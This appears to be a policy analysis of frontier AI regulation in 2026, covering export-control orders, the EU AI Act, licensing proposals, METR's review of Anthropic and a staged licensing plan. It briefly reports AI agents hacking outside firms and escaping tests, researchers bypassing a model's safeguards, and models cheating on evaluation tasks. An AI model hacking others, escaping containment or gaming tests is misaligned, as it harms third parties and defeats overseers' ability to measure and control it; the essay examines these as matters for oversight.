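A developer that doesn't know the criteria has a strong reason to agree to whatever officials ask. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI accepted the government's request to limit its release of GPT-5.6. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that OpenAI had certainly noticed what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but the order made refusing look riskier.

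When President Trump signed the June executive order, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argued that its voluntary testing would amount to compulsory licensing. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he writes that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements.

The progressive Center for American Progress warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election. The libertarian Cato Institute also worries about abuse. Writing for Cato in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) argues that the informal system may be worse than an "FDA for AI". An agency created by Congress would have to publish its reasons and hear appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate privately.

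Officials have good reasons to keep tests and bypasses secret, because developers can train a model to pass a published test and attackers can copy a published bypass. But the government could publish a criterion, such as "no known bypass may give more help than models already on sale", without publishing the test questions. Just Security suggests that Commerce explain the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other models are likely to have the same weakness.

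The government had still not published its framework on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner was unsure even which models it covered. That month, the White House and leading AI companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) calls it a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

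### Is access to a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. It had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with the legal basis for Commerce's order. One provision the department cited concerns military intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered all foreign nationals and did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. On 18 June, a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked whether the department had carried out the required interagency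 consultation and given the required public notice.

Commerce also had to show that giving someone access to a model is an export. Under its rules, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. A model's weights probably qualify as technology, but Fable 5's users receive only the model's answers to their prompts. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and has said that potential access to technology is not a release.

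The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the rules on release to foreigners in the United States do not cover that version.

Rozenshtein finds the government's authority more plausible. Some individual answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to develop attack tools. But that would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

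A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the case may never settle whether access is an export. Until a court or Congress does, other developers will not know whether they must obey a similar order.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has a firmer legal basis. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or up to €15 million if that turnover is below €500 million.

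The EU AI Act doesn't require developers to get the European Commission's approval before releasing a model, so it doesn't create a licence. Under Articles 92 and 93, the Commission can demand access to a model for testing and appoint independent experts to help. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer for safeguards. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding.

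The Commission therefore has to justify its intervention, but it can obtain the evidence to do so. A tenfold disagreement about a model's capability might be a good reason to evaluate the model, but it would probably not justify removing the model from the market.

According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. Their AI agents had hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies to its questions. Formal investigations could open as early as that month.

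*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Some argue that its research exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. A licence required only on release would have the same gap, because a developer could use a dangerous model internally without a licence.

### Proposals for approval by law

Under approval regulation, a developer may not release a model until a regulator has judged the evidence. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would work this way, as would Belfield's "release gate". The alternative is a power to block, which lets a developer release a model unless the regulator stops it. Like the burden of proof, this choice matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced.

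Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models if a statute makes the process transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would create such a power, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) summarises the senator's plan, which emphasises mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing.

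The Center for American Progress suggests Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict models. The government would have to disclose when it used the power, courts could review that use, and Congress might be able to overrule it. A temporary power suits a disputed estimate because officials can act on a serious warning but need better evidence to extend the restriction. Congress would have to limit renewals, or officials could extend a restriction indefinitely without that evidence.

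*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. A regulator could inspect how a company protects its weights, tests its models and handles incidents without determining any model's time horizon. It could also examine models the company uses only internally. This avoids part of the measurement problem, but the government would still need a way to decide what to do about a particular model when someone reported a dangerous bypass.

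### Constitutional objections in the United States

Under the major questions doctrine, a federal agency generally needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. Basing a licensing system for frontier AI on an old statute would therefore be risky. After the June executive order, Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without statutory authority.

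The First Amendment is a further obstacle because courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before someone speaks. It probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people create with the model's help, but not the weights, and the model has no speech rights of its own. Approval regulation could therefore survive a challenge, but Congress would have to design the procedure carefully.

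In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the censor and required a prompt court decision. If judges applied that standard to AI models, Congress could not simply make developers prove that their models were safe. The Court has been less strict about permits that do not depend on what people say, such as those for events in a park. Even for these permits, officials need adequate standards, and courts must be able to review their decisions. Secret criteria would be hard to defend under either approach.

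The James Madison Institute fears that the conditions would expand. A regulator might first ask for protection against cyber weapons and later ask why a model's output contradicted federal policy. Supporters of licensing can answer that the statute could list the dangers a regulator may consider and forbid conditions about opinions. A developer could then sue if the regulator exceeded those limits, though some developers might comply quietly to keep their release date.

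### Large firms and slower releases

Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of models would concentrate power. On the day of the executive order, ICLE warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that even voluntary reviews could favour established companies and slow innovation. Fixed costs are one reason licensing could favour larger companies. If getting a licence cost $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million would spend 20%.

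Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would cover only large developers, which partly answers this objection. Few small companies can afford to train a frontier model. But exempting small developers would not help a start-up that builds on another company's open weights if a licence stopped that company from publishing them. Restrictions on publishing weights therefore need stronger justification than duties to keep records or report misuse.

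Ball also objects to delay. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball argues that developers have only a few months to recover a model's costs before competitors catch up and profits shrink. If that period is four months, an 18-day shutdown uses up 15% of it. Ball adds that companies are building data centres to serve a worldwide market, not a hundred customers chosen by the US government.

The argument about lost time is strongest when a restriction affects only one company, as in Anthropic's case. If all the leading developers have to wait, each model may stay at the frontier for longer, though foreign competitors can still catch up. The point about data centres counts against customer lists and bans on foreigners, but much less against filters and reporting duties, which leave a model on sale everywhere. Ball's position also has a commercial side, because such rules would affect OpenAI,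 and The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* discusses his move there. In the same interview, he criticises the government for imposing worldwide export controls with "about 90 minutes' notice".

Cato objects to the informal system but does not support drug-style approval either, which Londoño considers deeply flawed for a fast-moving technology. Londoño wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and limits what regulators can do. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño, 2026) adds that a federal law should override state rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing.

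The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that a statute would give companies a standard to cite and courts a standard to enforce, though it accepts that a statute cannot stop a future administration from acting differently. A president who ignored the spirit of one law might ignore the next one too. The paper also calls for Congress to define each agency's role instead of putting one agency in charge of AI.

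The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that the June order creates the kind of government benchmark a licensing system would need. If Congress used that benchmark for licences, it would have to decide how much of it developers and courts could see. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Londoño expects the threat of a presidential veto to favour lighter rules.

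## Continued evaluation and triggers set in advance

A regulator that licenses a model for a few months needs new evidence before deciding whether to renew the licence. Some of that evidence exists only once people are using the model. But testing after release protects people only if a bad result changes the regulator's decision, which is more likely if the regulator has chosen its response in advance.

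### What testing after release can find

Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one conversation out of 100,000. A developer that runs 10,000 test conversations before release has about a 10% chance of seeing even one case. If the public then has ten million conversations a day with the model, about 100 of them will include dangerous help, and a developer that monitors use can find some of them.

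Outsiders also try things that the developer's testers missed, as Amazon's researchers did when they got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.

People also find better ways to draw out a model's abilities, such as improved agent software or longer instructions. Because METR's curves are so shallow, even a small improvement can considerably lengthen the measured time horizon without any change to the model's weights. An estimate made before release therefore describes the model with the tools its testers had at the time.

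Some effects appear only when many people use a model. A test can show that Claude Mythos Preview finds software flaws, but it took Project Glasswing to show that maintainers could not patch them fast enough.

Evidence from use can also be reassuring. Naam points out that from June to October 2026, the length of the real tasks OpenAI's models could finish inside the company at 80% reliability grew much more slowly than projections from METR's chart suggest.

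Continued evaluation cannot undo the harm that happens before anyone notices a problem. If a regulator tests a model every three months and a new method of misuse appears at a random time, the next test starts six and a half weeks later on average. If the test takes two weeks and the decision takes another two, people are exposed for more than ten weeks on average. If the developer has published the weights, they cannot be recalled, however quickly the regulator decides.

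### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Developers use their newest models internally before they release them, so a test of public models can miss the most capable ones. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess whole companies periodically instead of single models.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

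This was much better evidence than METR had in the spring. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's survey of staff who used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

METR's main estimate of the speed-up, a factor of 1.9, came from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. Brinsa explains that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4, below that interval. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

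METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra shows how it could nevertheless fit with a doubling of overall progress:

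1. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. If the two normally contribute equally and only the algorithms speed up, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double.
2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as time to think. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times the labour.
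3. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour as time passes.

Cotra allows for less than a tripling in the first step, which gives a range of four to nine times the labour at the start and perhaps ten times by now. The match with the polls is suggestive, but both figures are rough, because the calculation depends on assumed shares and the polls depend on people's poor judgment of their own productivity.

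### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, but METR could still say where the gaps were and whether its findings depended on them. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

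Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Disclosing the redacted evidence could help competitors go faster, which is a reason to keep it from them but not from a regulator that can protect it.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

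The results also came late. On 5 November, METR published its review of the models Anthropic had on 15 July, almost four months earlier. At the latest measured pace, a doubling every 3.6 months, the best models' time horizons would have doubled in between.

### State reporting and audit laws

METR was inside Anthropic by invitation, but state laws have started to make some reporting compulsory. The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act* describes the duties in California and New York. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

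A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

Prompt reports should help officials notice when several developers have the same problem. But a developer can report only the problems it detects, and the penalties may be too small to make it search thoroughly. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

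A yearly audit is also slow compared with the technology. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold between audits. A yearly audit can still be useful for checking things that change slowly, such as how well a company protects its model weights and whether it follows its own procedures.

### When a result changes nothing

A test helps a decision-maker only if its result could change what they do. METR found that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but this finding triggered none of the duties that follow a crossing, because those begin only when Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold.

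The finding did influence other people. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts to earlier dates. They all now expect that, unless there is a deliberate slowdown, AI will become good enough in 2027 that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without it. Before METR's report, the most bullish of them had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

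Published evaluations can change what voters, investors and legislators want, so they are worth having even without a trigger. But nobody can predict what those people will do or when, so a regulator responsible for a particular model cannot rely on them to act in time.

Anthropic used to have firmer triggers. Under its 2025 policy, the company could deploy a model that had crossed a capability threshold only after adding stronger safeguards and checking that the model did not need still stronger ones. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company later dropped its pledge to stop training if it could not be sure that a model past a certain threshold would be safe. One executive said it made little sense for a company to bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead".

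That objection is strongest against a trigger that binds only one company. A law could bind all domestic developers equally, though not foreign ones. A fixed trigger may also be wrong for circumstances nobody foresaw. A regulator can allow for this by making the prepared response automatic but letting a named official override it for a few weeks if they publish their reasons.

### Signposts, triggers and the last useful date

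Dutch water planners have a method for preparing such responses. They must protect the Rhine delta without knowing how fast the sea will rise, and a barrier can take decades to build. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) treats every policy as something that may stop working when conditions change, and calls the point where it no longer meets its goals an adaptation tipping point. Changing conditions can also create new opportunities.

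Planners draw the possible sequences of policies like a metro map, with time or changing conditions along one axis and points where they can switch policies. They choose a first action, keep later options open and decide what to monitor. Each thing they monitor, such as sea level, is called a signpost, and the value at which they start the next step is called a trigger.

The trigger has to come before the tipping point, because the next step takes time to carry out. Suppose a dyke is adequate until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and a barrier takes 20 years to build. Construction has to start when the rise reaches 30 centimetres if the sea is rising by one centimetre a year, or 10 centimetres if it is rising by two.

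AI capabilities grow by doubling, so the equivalent formula is:

trigger = limit × 2^(−time needed to respond / doubling time)

The table applies it to the hypothetical 40-hour limit on time horizons. The signpost is the horizon of a developer's newest model, and the regulator wants the next measure in place before that horizon reaches 40 hours.

| Time needed to respond | Trigger if horizons double every 7 months | Trigger if they double every 3.6 months |
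|---|---|---|
| Two weeks (using a clause in an existing licence) | 38 hours | 36 hours |
| Two months (negotiating new conditions) | 33 hours | 27 hours |
| Six months (building new tests) | 22 hours | 13 hours |

At the faster pace, a regulator that needed six months to respond would have to start at about the level METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. If the regulator prepares its response in advance, it can place the trigger much closer to the limit, so fewer harmless models set it off. But the formula assumes smooth growth, and one unusually capable new model could pass both the trigger and the limit at once.

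A switch must also happen early enough to help. Restricting a model with hacking skills stops helping once attackers can download an equivalent. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind, so restrictions on a model released in late June would stop helping sometime between late October and late January.

### Free experimentation up to a hard limit

A developer learns about its model sooner than the regulator does, and may not share what it learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask what a regulator should do when it doesn't know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether the developer can learn anything useful. In their model, the technology is either beneficial or harmful. The developer decides how far to develop it and always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would with the same beliefs, for example because other people bear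 some of the harm. Neither can reverse development.

The regulator looks for the rule that does best under the worst possible pattern of learning. With that rule, the developer pays a fixed fee to take part, pays nothing more for each additional step, and may not go past a hard limit.

Suppose, for example, that continuing yields 10 each for the developer and society if the technology is beneficial. If it is harmful, society loses 40, of which the developer bears only 10. The developer will continue if it thinks the chance of benefit is above 50%, while society would want the chance to be above 80%.

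- If the developer becomes pessimistic and puts the chance at 40%, it stops. The regulator would have wanted to stop as well, so there is no reason to interfere.
- If the chance is 65%, the developer continues although society would be better off if it stopped. The hard limit prevents this from going on indefinitely.

Koh and Sanguanmoo call the second situation "weak optimism". It can grow without any good evidence of safety. If the danger is a rare disaster, each month without one makes the developer slightly more hopeful, perhaps enough to keep going but not enough to justify the risk to everyone else. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that under a policy with no hard limit, such as a tax that rises steadily with development, the worst outcome for society can be arbitrarily bad.

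The regulator can raise or lower the limit as evidence arrives, but only if the evidence changes the regulator's own beliefs. A developer's assurance that its model is safe is not enough unless the regulator can check it. This is a reason to give regulators their own experts and tests.

In their 2026 work on speed limits, Koh and Sanguanmoo add that some side effects appear only after enough time has passed, however widely people use the technology. They also show that, in their model, a developer who goes more slowly than the limit never leaves society worse off than one who goes at the limit, so the regulator needs to set only a maximum speed.

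The theory has an important gap when applied to a disputed AI model, because it assumes that the developer and the regulator start with the same probability that the technology is beneficial and disagree only later, as the developer learns more. Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves cite a survey of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of AI's extreme risks differed by a factor of about 100. The mathematics supports a hard limit, but people whose initial estimates differ that much would set it in very different places.

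The limit also has to be something the regulator can measure. A cap on the number of users or a ban on publishing the weights would avoid the dispute about scoring that a cap on the model's time horizon would bring back. The developer of a hosted model can also withdraw public access after granting it, an advantage the theory leaves out.

### A plan for a model measured at 11, 71 or over 270 hours

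A regulator can combine these ideas into one plan. The dates below assume that a regulator had applied the plan to GPT-5.6 Sol from 26 June 2026, when OpenAI began its limited preview.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Only vetted users get access, and the weights stay on OpenAI's computers |
| 10 July | The regulator publishes a scoring rule |
| 10 August | The test result is due. If the model passes, the public gets access under a 90-day licence |
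| 8 November | A second test is due. If the model fails or the result is late, access returns to vetted users |

The scoring rule would separate how much useful work the model can do from how well it can hack. To measure useful work, evaluators would fix the bug behind each cheating attempt and rerun the task, so they wouldn't have to guess whether the model could have solved it honestly. To measure hacking skill, they would keep the original attempts and give credit for breaking through protections, but report this as a separate score with its own limit.

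The regulator would grant the licence only if the chance that the model's horizon exceeds 40 hours is at most 5%. The result of the rerun would then determine the next step:

- If the estimate stays near 11 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40, the chance is about 2.5%. The model gets the licence.
- If the estimate rises to around 71 hours because the model can do many of the tasks honestly, the chance is well above 5%. The model remains restricted.
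- If the estimate is over 270 hours, the model remains restricted, and the regulator also checks whether the vetted users need tighter safeguards.

The plan must say what happens if the evaluators are late through no fault of the developer. Otherwise a slow agency could remove a model from sale just by missing the deadline. One fair option is to extend the deadline once, by two weeks, and leave access unchanged during that time. After that the restriction would apply no matter who was at fault, so legislators would have to fund enough evaluators.

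The invented decision from earlier sections gives a rough estimate of the plan's value. Assume that the test flags 80% of highly capable models and 10% of others, and that benefits and harms build up evenly over a year. The table, which leaves out the second test, gives expected values for restricting the model for a month and a half, then licensing it if the test does not flag it and keeping the restriction if it does.

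| Option | Optimist | Moderate | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with continued evaluation | 8.4 | 3.4 | −12.4 |
| Conditional licence all year | 7.2 | 4.9 | −2.4 |
| Restricted access all year | 3.8 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Withholding all year | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The plan | 6.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 |

The moderate and the pessimist would each choose the plan over all four fixed options, even though their estimates of the chance of high capability differ fourfold. The optimist would rather release the model at once, and gives up about a fifth of the expected benefit by accepting the plan. These figures are based on invented benefits and a fairly good test, so they show how a sequence of steps can attract people who disagree, but not that this plan would succeed.

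### If the trigger relies on a weak test

The plan's value depends on how accurate its test is. If the test still flags 10% of less capable models, it must catch at least 46% of highly capable ones for the moderate to prefer the plan to an immediate licence, and at least 72% for the pessimist to prefer it to permanent restriction. Nobody has measured this detection rate for a time-horizon evaluation.

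Even with the bugs fixed, there would be too few long tasks. METR considered its old set unreliable above 16 hours, so a 40-hour limit needs tasks like those Kinniment and colleagues added in November, three months after the plan's first test. Without such tasks, the regulator would have to choose a lower limit or rely on other evidence. For example, it could run the same repaired tasks on models already on sale, which would show whether the new model was unusual even if its exact horizon remained unknown.

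Using several signposts can help if they have different weaknesses. Suppose three independent tests each flag half of highly capable models and 10% of the others. At least one test will flag 88% of the highly capable models, but also 27% of the others. In the invented decision, acting when any test flags a model would serve the moderate about as well as using one test alone, and would serve the pessimist much better. But three benchmarks made of similar software tasks would share many errors, so the regulator would also want a different kind of evidence, such as a trial with novices or records of misuse.

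A known trigger also gives the developer a reason to keep the score just below it. The regulator can publish the scoring rule and still keep the tasks secret.

### If the company controls the evidence

METR's work at Anthropic shows that many problems can arise even when a company cooperates. The public could not see the most important evidence, the company cancelled one check, and METR had to consider its future access. A less cooperative company could also send its data late.

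By default, the plan counts a missing result as a failure, so the developer gains nothing by delaying. The licence should also require the developer to let evaluators run the model themselves and should list the records they may inspect, so that the developer cannot drop a check halfway through. The regulator could see everything and publish a summary that leaves out commercial secrets.

Someone other than the developer has to choose and pay the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers, because their agreements with their sponsoring agencies restrict outside work. An extra assessor takes time and money, but the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff.

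Independent evaluators would still need the company's help to understand its systems, and a dishonest company could hide a more capable internal model. Whistleblower protections like California's are one of the few defences against that.

### If the product is popular

Officials may not want to withdraw a product that millions of people like. The FDA took three and a half years to remove Makena after its failed trial came out, and that drug had far fewer users than a leading AI model.

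Restricting access first avoids part of the problem, because the public loses nothing if the model fails the first test. A failure on the second test is harder to act on, because by November people would have built the model into their work and their employers would complain about losing it. Since the restriction returns automatically, an official has to sign something to keep the model on sale rather than to remove it. But the renewal can become a formality, as with European drug authorisations.

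A milder penalty is easier to carry out. The model would again be limited to vetted users instead of being withdrawn, so hospitals and security teams could keep using it. Everyone else could use the developer's previous model, as users of Fable 5 already do when they ask about hacking. The licence could also require developers to warn business customers that access might change, and to keep the older model running for the length of the licence.

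Triggers set in advance don't bind a legislature, which can change the law when voters are angry, but they do force officials who override a published rule to do so in public. The Fable 5 episode suggests that triggers also have to guard against hasty action as well as reluctance to act. The government restricted the newly released model within days, on evidence it didn't publish.

### If capabilities double within months

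Forecasts are a poor basis for setting fixed dates. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March, Cotra thought these forecasts were much too conservative.

Under the plan, the second test comes 135 days after restricted access begins. If the best models' horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in that time. OpenAI would probably have a better model by then, and a licence for GPT-5.6 Sol should not cover it. Each significantly different model would have to start again with vetted users. To avoid a queue, evaluators would need to begin while the developer was still using the model only internally.

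If AI speeds up research further, even that may be too slow. A shorter licence would help only until the tests took up most of its term. No schedule of product tests could then keep up, so the regulator would need to limit how fast developers move from one generation of models to the next, as Amodei's proposed waiting period would.

Rapid progress can also make a restriction pointless. The second test, on 8 November, falls inside the period when attackers might first be able to download a comparable open-weight model. If they can by then, restricting GPT-5.6 Sol to vetted users again would mainly hurt defenders, although it might still hold back casual attackers who cannot afford the chips to run a large open-weight model. As another signpost, evaluators should therefore run the same hacking tests on each leading open-weight model, and the regulator should end the restriction once one of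 them matches the restricted model and is cheap enough for casual attackers to run.
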